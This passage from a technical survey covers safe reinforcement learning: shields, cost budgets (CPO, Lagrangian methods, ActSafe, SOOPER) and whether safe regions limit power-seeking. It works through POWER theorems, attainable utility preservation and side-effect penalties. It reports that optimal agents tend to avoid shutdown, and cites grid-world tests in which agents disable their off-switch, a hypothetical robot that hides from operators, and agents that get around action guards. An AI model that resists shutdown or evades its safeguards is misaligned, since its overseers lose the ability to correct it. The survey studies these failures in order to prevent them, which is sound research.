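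Neither of these filters is provably perfect in the theorem's sense, so the tests show that good approximations can work in practice, but not what happens when a filter is much too cautious.

The theorem's requirement that the same filter stay in place matters because the agent may come to depend on it. Suppose the robot beside the ice in row 2 proposes to go east, and the shield always sends it north instead. Proposing "east" then has the same result and reward as proposing "north", so the robot has no reason to prefer "north". Its finished policy may be to go east. The shield would still send the robot safely round the ice, but the robot would drive onto the ice if the shield were turned off.

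Alshiekh and colleagues also conclude that a shield has to stay on after training if it gives an unsafe proposal the reward of the safe action that replaces it, because the agent never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions. Penalising unsafe proposals helps the agent learn to avoid them, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that it doesn't guarantee a safe final policy. A preemptive shield, which removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses, has a similar problem because the agent never finds out what those actions do.

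These arguments are about how the training works and don't show how often agents fail once their filters are off. For some tasks, removing the filter may make little difference. But a good safety record with a filter is not evidence that the policy would be safe without it, so anyone who copies only the policy should test it again.

### Events that the model leaves out

All these guarantees depend on the model, and Alshiekh and colleagues' shield can stop working when the model turns out to be wrong. If an event occurs that the model rules out, their game counts it as a win for the agent, because the shield only has to work in environments that match the model. In the water-tank game, such an event leads to what they call a "paradise state", from which the agent can no longer lose. If a burst pipe poured in 5 litres per second, the game would enter this state, and the shield would permit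 every action from then on. An engineer could have the system shut the valve instead, but the proof wouldn't cover this.

A shield also enforces only the rules it is given. The Seaquest shield controlled when the submarine surfaced but did not protect it from enemies. The shield read the depth, oxygen and number of divers directly from the game's internal data, while the learning agent saw only the screen. A real submarine would have to rely on sensors, and a wrong oxygen reading could lead the shield to permit an unsafe action.

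Pranger and Könighofer created software that connects shields to standard learning programs. They say the main remaining requirement is a model of the environment. Their software can generate one automatically for a family of simple grid worlds. For other tasks, engineers have to write the model and a function that translates the agent's observations into the model's states.

For an AI agent that operates a computer, such a model would have to describe what every command might do, including commands that run programs the agent has just written. The guard that Waghmare and Sufi tested on software agents checks actions at the same point as a post-posed shield, but it classifies tools by how easily people can reverse their effects instead of solving a game. It therefore can't prove that a harmless-looking action leaves a safe way to continue, and a capable agent may get around it with actions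 its designers didn't consider.

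## Cost budgets and learned world models

Engineers compute a shield from a model of the environment, but they rarely have such a model for a robot that has many joints or steers by camera. They can often still recognise harm when it happens, for example by counting collisions. A cost budget needs only such a count, and the agent has to learn which behaviour keeps the expected total within the budget.

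### A ceiling on the average

A constrained Markov decision process, or constrained MDP, is an MDP that gives each step a cost as well as a reward. The task is to

maximise J_r(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to J_c(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d.

Here π is the policy, r the reward, c the cost and d the budget. E averages over runs of the policy, and the discount factor γ makes later steps count less. A task can have several costs, each with its own budget.

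Without a separate cost, the designer would have to decide how much reward to subtract for a collision. If the penalty is too small, the agent crashes whenever doing so increases its total reward, and if it is too large, the agent may not move at all. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, argue that keeping reward and cost separate prevents an agent from earning a high reward through harmful behaviour. This works only for harm that the cost measures. In their test with a remote-controlled race car, the cost of hitting a tyre depends on the car's kinetic energy, so a collision at half the speed has a quarter of the cost.

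A cost budget allows some crashes unless it is set to 0. Suppose the budget d is 0.1 and a crash has a cost of 1. A policy that crashes in one episode out of ten meets the budget exactly, so an agent that follows such policies for 1,000 training episodes crashes about 100 times without using a forbidden policy.

Discounting loosens the limit further. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 at step 500 adds less than 0.007 to the discounted total. A policy that incurs a cost of 1 at every step from step 700 onwards has a discounted cost of about 0.09, which is within a budget of 0.1.

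Designers can limit a measure other than the average cost. *TRC* (2023) uses the conditional value at risk, the average cost over the worst share of episodes. The policy that crashes in one episode out of ten has an average cost of 1 over its worst 10% of episodes, so it would fail a limit of 0.1 on that measure.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, note that linear programming can find the best policy within a budget if the task is small and its transition probabilities are known. For larger tasks, a common choice is the Lagrangian or primal-dual method, which turns the budget into a penalty with a variable weight λ. The agent maximises

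J_r(π) − λ( J_c(π) − d ),

and after each round of training the program adjusts the weight:

λ ← max{ 0, λ + η( J_c(π) − d ) }.

The step size η determines how fast λ changes. The weight rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under.

For example, a robot can take a shortcut, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, or a detour, with a reward of 6 and no cost. The budget is 0.1, η is 0.5 and λ starts at 0. The shortcut is worth 10 − λ to the robot and the detour is worth 6, so the robot prefers the shortcut until λ reaches 4. Each round of shortcuts exceeds the budget by 0.9 and raises λ by 0.45. The robot takes the shortcut for nine rounds, at ten times the permitted cost, before λ reaches 4.05 and it switches to the detour.

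The detour is 0.1 under budget, so λ then falls by 0.05 per round. Once λ drops below 4, the robot takes the shortcut again, and λ jumps to 4.40. From then on, the robot takes the shortcut in one round in ten. Its average cost over many rounds is 0.1, as intended, but in each shortcut round it follows a policy that breaks the budget. The best permitted policy would choose the shortcut at random 10% of the time.

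A real learner changes its policy gradually, so its behaviour swings less abruptly. But the penalty weight rises only after an overrun, so the agent usually has to exceed the budget before the penalty restrains it.

### Small steps within the budget

Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization, or CPO, to keep the agent close to its budget throughout training. CPO predicts the cost of a new policy before the agent uses it. The prediction relies on the cost advantage A_c(s, a), which is the extra future cost the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then returns to its current policy. There is a matching advantage A_r for reward. From the current policy π_k, the algorithm looks for a policy π that will

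maximise E[ A_r(s, a) ] subject to J_c(π_k) + E[ A_c(s, a) ] / (1 − γ) ≤ d and KL(π, π_k) ≤ κ.

The states s come from runs of the old policy, and the actions a are those the new policy would take. KL measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ on average, and κ limits this difference. If the old policy has a cost of 8 and the budget is 10, CPO accepts a change predicted to add 1.5 but not one predicted to add 3.

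The prediction ignores the fact that a new policy visits different states, so it is reliable only for small changes. Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error:

J_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2κ) γ ε / (1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy's actions have in any state. With γ = 0.99, κ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the last term is 140. If no step can cost more than 1, the discounted cost of a whole run can't exceed 100, so the bound rules out nothing at these values. κ would have to be about 0.0000005 to reduce the possible overrun to 1.

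Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that never exceeds the budget in theory, but they expect its steps to be too small in practice. CPO drops that guarantee in exchange for larger steps. It also estimates the current cost from a limited number of runs, and according to *TRC* it solves a simplified problem that approximates the reward and cost as linear and the KL limit as quadratic.

Achiam and colleagues used CPO to train neural network policies with thousands of parameters for simulated walking robots, and they report that it enforced the constraints successfully. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless counts CPO among the methods that do not ensure safety during learning. The theory supports this view, because CPO's bound permits overruns that can be larger than the budget.

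### Using uncertainty twice

CPO reacts to the costs that the agent has already run up. An agent that learns a world model, meaning a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action, can test a policy in its own predictions first. Early in training these predictions are poor, so the agent also needs to know where they might be wrong. It therefore keeps a set of plausible models,

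|f(s, a) − μ(s, a)| ≤ βσ(s, a),

where f is a possible rule for the next state, μ the best prediction and σ the uncertainty. This is the error band from SafeOpt, applied to the way the world changes instead of a safety margin.

Suppose three models remain plausible and the budget is 10. They predict these costs for three policies:

| Policy | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 6 |
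| B | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| C | 2 | 6 | 9 |

The agent uses pessimism to decide which policies are permitted and optimism to choose which of those to try. Policy B is off limits because model 3 predicts it would cost 14, even though the average prediction is only about 7. Among the permitted policies, the agent tries C because the models' predictions differ more for C than for A. If the results contradict model 3, the agent discards that model. The highest remaining prediction for B is then 6, so B joins the safe set without the agent having tried it.

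### ActSafe expands first and earns later

ActSafe, an algorithm by As and colleagues, works in two stages. It starts with a safe set of policies known to meet the budget, perhaps from a simulator or demonstrations. In the first stage, the agent ignores the task's reward. It repeatedly runs the safe policy that would take it through the states and actions with the greatest total uncertainty, then updates the model and the safe set. After a fixed number of episodes, the second stage begins, and the agent looks for the policy in the safe set that earns the most reward.

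The first stage is needed because the best policy may lie outside the initial safe set. An agent that only pursues reward has no reason to run low-reward policies, even if the data from them would certify more policies as safe.

In the theoretical version, a new policy π joins the safe set if a policy π′ already in the set satisfies

P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d.

P is the highest cost that any plausible model predicts, and D limits how much the cost can change between the two policies. D grows quickly even if the policies' actions differ only slightly, because a small early difference can affect all later states. For a run of T steps, it adds up

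L_c Δ + T·C·L_f Δ / σ_w

over the steps, with a cap on each part. Δ is the difference between the two policies' actions, C the highest possible cost per step and σ_w the size of the random noise. L_c and L_f are Lipschitz constants for the cost and the motion. If T = 100, σ_w = 0.1 and the other three constants are 1, and if π′ might cost 4 out of a budget of 10, then π qualifies only if its actions differ from those of π′ by less than about 0.00006 at every step. For a motor that takes commands between −1 and 1, this is hardly a new policy.

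As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. After enough episodes, ActSafe also finds a policy within ε of the best one that an agent could certify in a chosen number of expansions if it knew the motion to accuracy ε. The number of episodes required is very large and grows at least as fast as T⁶/ε², where T is the number of steps per episode. Going from 10 steps to 1,000 multiplies that number by at least a trillion.

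The proof assumes that the cost function is known, that the noise is Gaussian, that the Lipschitz constants exist and that the unknown motion has a norm of at most B. Fiedler and colleagues' objection to SafeOpt also applies here, because B affects the width of the error band and nobody can measure it directly from the machine.

Checking the distance rule for every policy is impractical, so As and colleagues use a simpler rule that treats a policy as safe if no plausible model predicts a cost above d. This rule is also safe if one of the plausible models is correct. It lets the agent move directly to a very different policy, as long as the model has little uncertainty about everything that policy would do.

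### From pendulums to cameras

As and colleagues first tested ActSafe with Gaussian process models on a swinging pendulum and on a pole attached to a moving cart. On the pendulum, rotating faster than a set speed incurred a cost, and the budget was 0, so the agent was not allowed to exceed that speed at all. The agents explored for ten episodes. ActSafe incurred no cost on either task, but OPAX, an exploration algorithm with no safety limit, and a version of ActSafe without pessimism both did. ActSafe ended with a lower reward than the other two.

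Even these tests did not follow the theorem exactly. To find the worst case, the program simulated several runs with random draws from the model's predictions and took the one with the highest cost. It also discouraged overruns with a large penalty instead of forbidding them. The good result is therefore evidence for the method, but the proof doesn't cover it.

For harder tasks, the main benchmark was Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei published in 2019. A robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding obstacles and hazard zones. The usual budget is a total cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode. If each step in a hazard zone adds a cost of 1, a robot can spend 25 steps there in every episode and still count as safe.

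The robot in As and colleagues' study received only camera images. Gaussian processes are too slow for image input, so the agent used an ensemble, several neural networks trained separately on the same task. Each network compressed the images into an internal state and predicted the next state, and the agent used the disagreement between the networks as its measure of uncertainty. It added this disagreement, multiplied by a hand-chosen weight, to the cost. The policy had 750,000 parameters.

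A network with random initial weights can't predict what is safe, so every agent could exceed the budget freely during a warm-up and had to be safe only afterwards. The warm-up lasted 200,000 of the 5 million total steps, the length of 200 full episodes. As and colleagues compare it to a supervised setting where mistakes do no harm.

After the warm-up, ActSafe exceeded the budget much less on every task than CPO and two methods with learned world models. It earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA, one of those two methods. Most of these results from As and colleagues are curves without exact figures, so it is hard to say how large the differences are.

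As and colleagues also compared two ways of enforcing the budget inside ActSafe. A Lagrangian version kept exceeding the budget even after the warm-up. The standard version uses a logarithmic barrier, which adds a multiple of log(d − J_c) to the objective, where d is the budget and J_c is the predicted cost. This term falls without limit as J_c approaches d, so it pushes the agent back before it exceeds the budget. The barrier considerably reduced the number of unsafe episodes but slightly lowered the reward. However, the algorithm's guarantee requires unbiased estimates, and As and colleagues acknowledge that they can't formally meet this condition.

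Exploring for its own sake mattered most where rewards were rare. On three Safety Gym tasks with few hints about where the goal was, ActSafe did far better than an agent that only pursued reward, and it exceeded the cost budget once, on one task. On a task where a cart has to swing up a pole, ActSafe succeeded after 1 million steps of exploration, while OPAX failed after 1 million and succeeded after 1.25 million. As and colleagues explain that OPAX spread its exploration over a larger space, including unsafe states. The safe zone was the middle of the track, where the cart also had to be to earn its reward, so the safety limit steered the agent toward the reward. If the reward had been near the edge, the limit would have steered the agent away from it.

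### SOOPER and its fallback policy

An agent that uses ActSafe may earn almost no task reward in the first stage, because that stage gives it no incentive to do the task. Wendl and colleagues' algorithm, SOOPER, explores and learns the task at the same time. It starts with a prior policy, a cautious policy that already meets the budget but performs poorly. Engineers can train this policy in a simulator or from old data.

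During a real episode, SOOPER tracks the cost so far. Before each action, it also estimates the highest cost that could follow if the agent took that action and then switched to the prior policy. If the two costs add up to less than the budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the prior policy takes over for the rest of the episode.

Suppose the budget is 10 and discounting is negligible. The agent has incurred a cost of 4, and the pessimistic estimate of future cost is 5. The total of 9 is within budget, so the agent may act. A few steps later, the incurred cost is 6 and the estimate is 4.5. The total of 10.5 exceeds the budget, so the prior policy takes over. Fisac and colleagues' safe controller returned control to the learner once the drone was back inside its region, but in SOOPER the learner does not regain control until the next episode.

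The agent can also spend any budget the prior policy would have left unused, which lets it visit states that policy would avoid. But the estimate covers only the expected cost, so an unlucky run can still go over budget.

Calculating the worst case over all plausible models is too difficult, so SOOPER uses the best prediction and adds λ_pessimism·σ to the cost at every step. The theorem requires a large λ_pessimism. With a maximum cost of 1, a maximum kernel value of 1, γ = 0.99, four state variables, β = 2 and noise of 0.1, it is 5,940. An uncertainty σ of 0.001 at a single step then adds about 6 to the estimated cost.

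### One objective for exploring and expanding

The agent trains in simulated runs of its own model. Whenever the prior policy would take over, the simulated run ends, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward that the prior policy would have earned from there. It therefore learns to avoid a takeover if it can safely do better itself. In episode n, it chooses the policy

π_n = argmax E[ Σ γᵗ ( r̃(sₜ, aₜ) + (λ_explore + λ_expand) ‖σ_n(sₜ, aₜ)‖ ) ].

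Here r̃ is the reward with this adjustment for early endings, and the rest is a bonus for going where the model is uncertain. Wendl and colleagues give the bonus two weights because their proof has to account for two kinds of lost reward. λ_explore accounts for reward lost because the agent's model is inaccurate, and λ_expand for reward lost when the pessimistic test triggers a switch to the prior policy that the best safe policy would not have needed.

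Both weights multiply the same uncertainty, so an agent with weights of 2 and 3 behaves exactly like one with weights of 4 and 1. SOOPER therefore does not separately measure whether an action would enlarge the safe set, whereas SafeOpt does this with its expanders. The agent is still rewarded for collecting data that widens what it may do, which matters for the question of option-seeking. This bonus shrinks as the model becomes more certain.

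Wendl and colleagues prove that the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, with probability at least 1 − δ. They also limit the regret, which is the total reward the agent gives up compared with the best safe policy. If that policy earns 100 per episode and the agent earns 60, 80 and 90 in its first three, its regret is 70. After N episodes, it is at most of the order of

Γ^{7/2} √N,

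where Γ is the most information that the data could provide about the environment. If Γ grows slowly enough, the average loss per episode falls towards zero. But if Γ grows as fast as N^{1/7} or faster, the formula no longer guarantees this. ActSafe's theorem, by comparison, says nothing about how much reward the agent gives up during the first stage.

The assumptions are similar to ActSafe's, with known Lipschitz constants and a known limit on the norm. The prior policy also has to meet the budget under every model that is plausible at the start. Wendl and colleagues also assume that the prior policy's expected cost from any state is no higher than that of the best safe policy. This is a strong assumption for a policy trained in a simulator, because the learner may hand control to it in a state the simulator never produced.

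### SOOPER in simulation and on a real car

The main experiment used five simulated tasks, including Safety Gym navigation, a walking humanoid and a race car. The prior policies came from simulations with slightly wrong physics, such as a different pole length or motor strength. Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with two standard methods for constrained MDPs, one of them Lagrangian, and with SAILR, which, like SOOPER, switches to a backup policy. All the agents started from the same prior policy. SOOPER stayed within the budget on every task throughout training. On each task, no other method that stayed within the budget earned clearly more reward than SOOPER.

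In one test, SOOPER controlled a pole on a cart using three small greyscale camera images at a time. It stayed within the budget and performed nearly as well as possible. The network that processed the images had already been trained in a simulation with altered physics, so the agent did not have to learn to interpret images while staying safe.

The hardware test used the remote-controlled race car, which had to steer around three tyres to reach a goal while the program sent commands 60 times per second. In five repetitions, SOOPER stayed within the budget during training and ended with roughly twice the prior policy's reward. This is stronger evidence than another simulation would be, because the delays and the car's tyre slip were real, but it comes from only one car on one short course.

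Further tests show which parts of the algorithm matter:

- **Early endings.** Without them, the agent got no signal when the prior policy took over, and its costs stayed high on two tasks. With them, it relied on the prior policy less and less. Alshiekh and colleagues raised the same problem with shields that correct an agent without penalising it.
- **Learning from the prior policy.** When Wendl and colleagues halved the radius of the goal in a Safety Gym task, agents that learned from scratch failed to master it in 200 episodes. An agent that started from the prior policy but used simple braking as its fallback was safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER.
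- **Size of the bonus.** With a small bonus, the agent failed to expand its safe set, and with a large one it explored too much and lost reward. The best value lay in between, so a designer has to find it by trial.
- **Unexpected noise.** SOOPER stayed within the budget when random errors of up to 0.25 disturbed commands that range from −1 to 1, although the theory assumes a different kind of noise.

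### Where the proofs stop

Both safety theorems, like SafeOpt's proof, need an error band that always contains the truth. Wendl and colleagues establish this for Gaussian processes with a known limit on the norm, and so do As and colleagues. The results with cameras, walking robots and the race car all come from ensembles of neural networks, and neither paper proves that the band is wide enough for those.

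Disagreement between networks is a useful warning of prediction error, but it does not bound that error. Suppose five networks trained on driving data from dry roads all predict that a car will stop within 10 metres. They may all make the same prediction on ice, and their disagreement would then be zero where the error is greatest. Engineers can use new data to check and correct the width of the uncertainty band around the predictions, but only where the agent is already allowed to go.

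Reported safety in these experiments is also an average, which could hide a rare run with a very high cost. As and colleagues estimated the cost on Safety Gym from 50 episodes at a time, and Wendl and colleagues generally used 128 runs. Wendl and colleagues describe limiting the probability of entering particular states as an open problem, along with learning from a single run without resets.

A developer can use a Lagrangian penalty with any AI agent built on a large language model if its runs receive a numerical cost, because the method needs no list of states and no model of the world. But the penalty offers no protection during learning, and the agent has an incentive to cause harm that the cost doesn't measure. The stronger guarantees of ActSafe and SOOPER don't carry over to such agents, and neither do a shield's, because nobody has a model that covers every effect the agent's actions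 might have.

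## Does a safe region check option-seeking?

An agent confined to a safe region can reach fewer states, so it may have less chance to gain options that its task doesn't require. But many safe exploration methods expand the region as the data allow, and SOOPER rewards the agent for collecting data that expand it. A measure of options that doesn't depend on any particular goal helps compare these effects.

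### A measure of options

Turner and colleagues define the POWER of a state as the average reward per step that the best policy could earn from there, taken over many possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E_R[ V*_R(s, γ) − R(s) ].

Here R is a random reward function, V*_R is the total discounted reward of the best policy for R, and E_R averages over draws of R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

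Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. A dead end has a POWER of 1/2, because the agent has to accept whatever reward it finds there. If γ is close to 1 and the agent can choose among n dead ends, its POWER is n/(n + 1), the average value of the highest of n such numbers. On the six-square strip, the rover can park on any square it reaches, so square C has a POWER of 5/6. After the drop to D, the rover can reach only two squares and the POWER is 2/3.

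This definition assumes that the agent knows the best policy. By that standard, anyone who buys a lottery ticket has the power to win, because some policy picks the winning number. Turner and colleagues therefore add a version, usable POWER, based on the best policy the agent knows. In one of their examples, the agent can reach five end states. With uniform rewards, its usable POWER is 1/2 if it acts at random, 3/4 once it knows how to reach three of them, and 5/6 once it knows how to reach all five. Exploration makes an agent more powerful in this sense even if nothing in the environment changes, and a limit that slows exploration delays the gain.

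### Three branches

Suppose an agent stands at a fork with three branches, which lead to one, two and three end states. It knows its rewards, which are again independent and uniform, and γ is close to 1, so only its end state matters. Each of the six end states is equally likely to be the best, so the branches are optimal with probability 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2.

| | First branch | Second branch | Third branch | POWER at the fork |
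|---|---|---|---|---|
| End states | 1 | 2 | 3 | |
| Chance of being optimal, all open | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 6/7 |
| Chance of being optimal, third barred | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 3/4 |

The third branch is optimal most often because it contains half of the places where the best reward might be. This is true even though nobody designed the agent to prefer having options.

Now suppose the agent can certify the third branch by taking a measurement inside the region, and then return to the fork. The measurement is worth taking if the best of the six end states lies in the third branch, which happens for half of all reward draws. POWER at the fork returns to about 6/7 even before the agent takes the measurement, because POWER counts everything the agent could eventually do. A limit takes away almost none of a patient agent's POWER if the agent can lift it through its own measurements.

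### What the theorems cover

Turner and colleagues prove more general results that don't need uniform rewards. They take a reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards to the states. One action tends to be optimal over another if, for every reward function, at least as many of these versions favour it as favour the other. At the fork, for example, a reward function might give 1 at the end of the first branch and 0 at the other end states. Moving the 1 among the end states gives six versions, of which one favours the first branch, two favour the second and three favour the third.

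One of their theorems holds for every discount factor, but only when the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after the other, with different states in the same arrangement. The agent must also be unable to reach either group of states any other way. A second theorem applies to more environments, but only to agents that maximise their long-run average reward. Such agents tend to end up in the larger of two separate sets of end states or cycles. They therefore tend to avoid shutdown, because an agent that is off can't reach any other state. In Pac-Man, most reward functions make it best not to die immediately, even though most of them don't resemble the game's score.

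More POWER doesn't always make an action more likely to be optimal. In Turner and colleagues' counterexample, one route leads directly to two end states. A second route leads to a third end state and, by a longer path, to the same two. The second route has a POWER of 3/4, compared with 2/3 for the first, but it is optimal for only a third of reward draws. For the other two thirds it is a detour, just as the measurement at the fork is a detour for half of all goals.

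These theorems describe optimal policies in fully observable environments with a finite number of states. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that designers try to choose good reward functions rather than random ones. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to many agents that aren't optimal. The agent's decision-making only has to be retargetable, which roughly means that changing its goal can redirect its choices towards the larger set of options.

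The theorems show which choices would serve most goals, but a trained system may not make them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats it as open whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as a disadvantage, and notes that Turner himself has argued that trained policies don't optimise their reward. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that Turner and colleagues' theorem gives no basis for expecting AI agents to pursue their goals to the point of catastrophe.

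### The argument for confinement

The argument that a safe region checks option-seeking makes four claims:

1. The agent can't use options outside the region.
2. The safety measure keeps the options that confer power outside the region.
3. Nothing inside the region gives the agent a reason to widen it.
4. The behaviour that the agent learns inside the region continues after its operators lift the limit.

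If either of the first two claims is false, the region doesn't confine the agent in the way that matters. The confinement lasts only if the third is true, and it is false for SafeOpt, SafeMDP and their successors, which widen the region by design. The fourth matters only if someone will eventually let the agent out.

### Options the agent can't use

A limit can fail in practice, especially against a capable agent. If this one works, the agent can't pass through forbidden states or use anything it could reach only through them. In the three-branch example, permanently barring the third branch lowers the agent's POWER from 6/7 to 3/4.

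However, the limit doesn't remove the preference for options. With the third branch barred, two thirds of all goals favour the second branch, which has more end states than the first. If the safe region contains ways to gain power, the agent has the same reasons to use them as it would without the limit.

An agent may gain little POWER inside the region if it can undo every move. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in either direction in one step, with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, such a step changes POWER by at most 0.01. An agent standing next to a tool that it can pick up and put down has almost as much POWER as one holding the tool. A move can change POWER by a large amount only if the agent can't quickly reverse it. If the region has no such moves, the people who draw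 its boundary largely determine the agent's POWER in advance.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also gives some support to confinement. It argues that theoretical results of this kind are more likely to predict what an agent will do if the agent could gain absolute or near-absolute power. A region that excludes opportunities to gain such power would weaken the prediction, but this helps only if the safety measure detects those opportunities.

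### What slopes and collisions leave out

SafeMDP's rover has to stay off steep slopes. This constraint allows it to take a flat road to a rock or to the station's only fuel depot. Similarly, a limit on collisions allows a robot to lock every door in a building, as long as it doesn't bump into anything. Both constraints measure damage, so they don't rule out states that give the agent a great deal of power without being steep or causing a crash.

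Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) make a related objection to safe reinforcement learning in general in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. These methods focus on preventing irrecoverable mistakes during training, but an agent given the wrong objective can avoid all such mistakes and still learn a very bad policy.

Some measures do track options. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward if the agent makes states harder to reach. The penalty is a constant β times

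d = (1/|S|) Σ_s max( R(s′; s) − R(s_t; s), 0 ).

S is the set of all states, s_t is the agent's current state, and s′ is a baseline state. R(x; y) measures how easily the best policy gets from x to y. If the rover drops from C to D, it loses access to three of the six squares, so d is 0.5 if travel time doesn't count. A simpler measure depends only on whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. It gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, so an agent that has broken one has no reason to avoid breaking the others.

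The choice of baseline matters as much as the formula. The paper tested three on small grid worlds:

| Baseline | Meaning | Behaviour that some penalties produced |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The agent took sushi off a conveyor belt before a person could eat it |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent saved a vase, collected its reward and put the vase back to break |
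| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Neither of these |

The third baseline has its own weakness. If a robot is driving on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car adds no harm compared with a crash, so the robot gets no penalty for it.

### Counting gains as well as losses

Relative reachability penalises only losses. An agent that collects new options pays nothing, so this measure can't check option-seeking. Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, penalises changes in both directions. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and the agent pays for changing how well it could pursue them:

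R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s), where PENALTY(s, a) = Σ_i | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅) |.

Q_i(s, a) is the most the agent could earn on auxiliary goal i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. SCALE is the sum of the values Q_i(s, ∅), and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Turner and colleagues penalize gains in options as well as losses because an agent can gain options by avoiding shutdown. Suppose a factory robot predicts that its operators will switch it off if it does nothing. If it hides, it keeps far more options than it would have when switched off. A penalty on losses alone wouldn't count this gain, but AUP would penalize it as a large change.

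Tests of the idea used five small grid worlds and 30 random auxiliary goals. The agent should not push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or stop a pallet on its way to a person.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Passed | Passed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
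| AUP, losses only | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| AUP, one step ahead | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| AUP, nine steps ahead | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |

The AUP agent that compared outcomes only one step ahead failed the off-switch test because shutdown came two steps later. After one idle step it could still disable the switch, so idling hardly changed what it could achieve. With an auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on and γ = 0.996, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1 before scaling. Comparing with actual shutdown would make it 250. This agent avoided disabling the switch only when the penalty weight λ was above 1. At that weight, it also stopped finishing tasks that end the episode, because the penalty for ending it exceeded the reward.

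AUP has the same difficulty with a safe region that the agent can widen. At the fork, an agent that waits can still measure later, so its attainable rewards are almost the same either way and the penalty is close to zero. Looking nine steps ahead doesn't help, because the opportunity to measure doesn't expire, unlike the opportunity in the off-switch case.

Designers could avoid this by calculating the auxiliary values as if the region were fixed. The measurement would then raise the average attainable reward from 3/4 to 6/7, a relative increase of one seventh. With λ = 0.67, the setting in the experiments, the penalty would be about 0.1. If reaching an end state earns a reward of at most 1, and only once, this penalty would deter agents that had little to gain from the third branch.

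AUP also has drawbacks. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* points out that a penalty on all changes can hinder an agent from making good ones. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, list three limitations of the original method: it requires computing the best value for every auxiliary goal, it offers no principled way to choose λ, and it doesn't guarantee how often the agent will cause harm. They adapt the penalty to language-model agents by replacing the auxiliary goals' values with scores from other overseers. Turner's (2022) thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, covers both AUP and the POWER theorems. He reports that AUP also works in more complex environments, but says he has no approach that reliably prevents power-seeking.

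*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that AUP protects the agent's own future options. The paper instead applies safe-set reasoning to harm to the people or beings in the system's care. Preserving the agent's options does not rule out such harm, because an agent can harm someone without changing what it could achieve on any of its auxiliary goals.

Another measure is empowerment, the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about later states. In a deterministic world, it is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. At the fork, empowerment is about 2.6 bits when six end states are open and 1.6 bits when three are. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) proposes a way to estimate it from records of such agents' behaviour, so engineers can in principle track the options of systems that have no list of states.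 The paper proposes the estimate as an evaluation and warns that training an agent to maximise empowerment could encourage unsafe exploration.

A limit based on empowerment would also miss some harm. If an agent replaces the sushi on the belt with a vase, the number of reachable states may stay the same even though the sushi is gone.

### Being able to return and agreeing to return

Returnability also concerns options, but it protects the agent's own. Moldovan and Abbeel's δ-safe policies preserve the agent's ability to return home, so it has to avoid places it can't leave. At C on the strip, a rover that must be certain of returning can use squares A, B and C, which gives it a POWER of 3/4. This is less than the 5/6 of a rover with no limit, but more than the 2/3 left after the drop. With uniformly distributed rewards and γ close to 1, staying up is optimal for three fifths of all goals,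 and for these the condition forbids only what the agent would have avoided anyway.

A rover that can return to base may still ignore an order to do so. Being able to return is useful for many goals, but obeying the order may be useful for only a few. Shutdown is even harder to reconcile with returnability, because an agent that is off can't go anywhere. If designers include "off" as a state in the model, a strict returnability condition excludes it, just as it excludes a crater the rover can't climb out of.

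In the off-switch tests in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, whether an agent disabled the switch depended on the penalty's baseline and on which changes the penalty counted. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch if the penalty counted only losses in reachability or attainable reward, but left it alone if the penalty also counted gains. With the starting state as the baseline, every penalised agent left the switch alone. The paper's explanation is that disabling the switch is irreversible.

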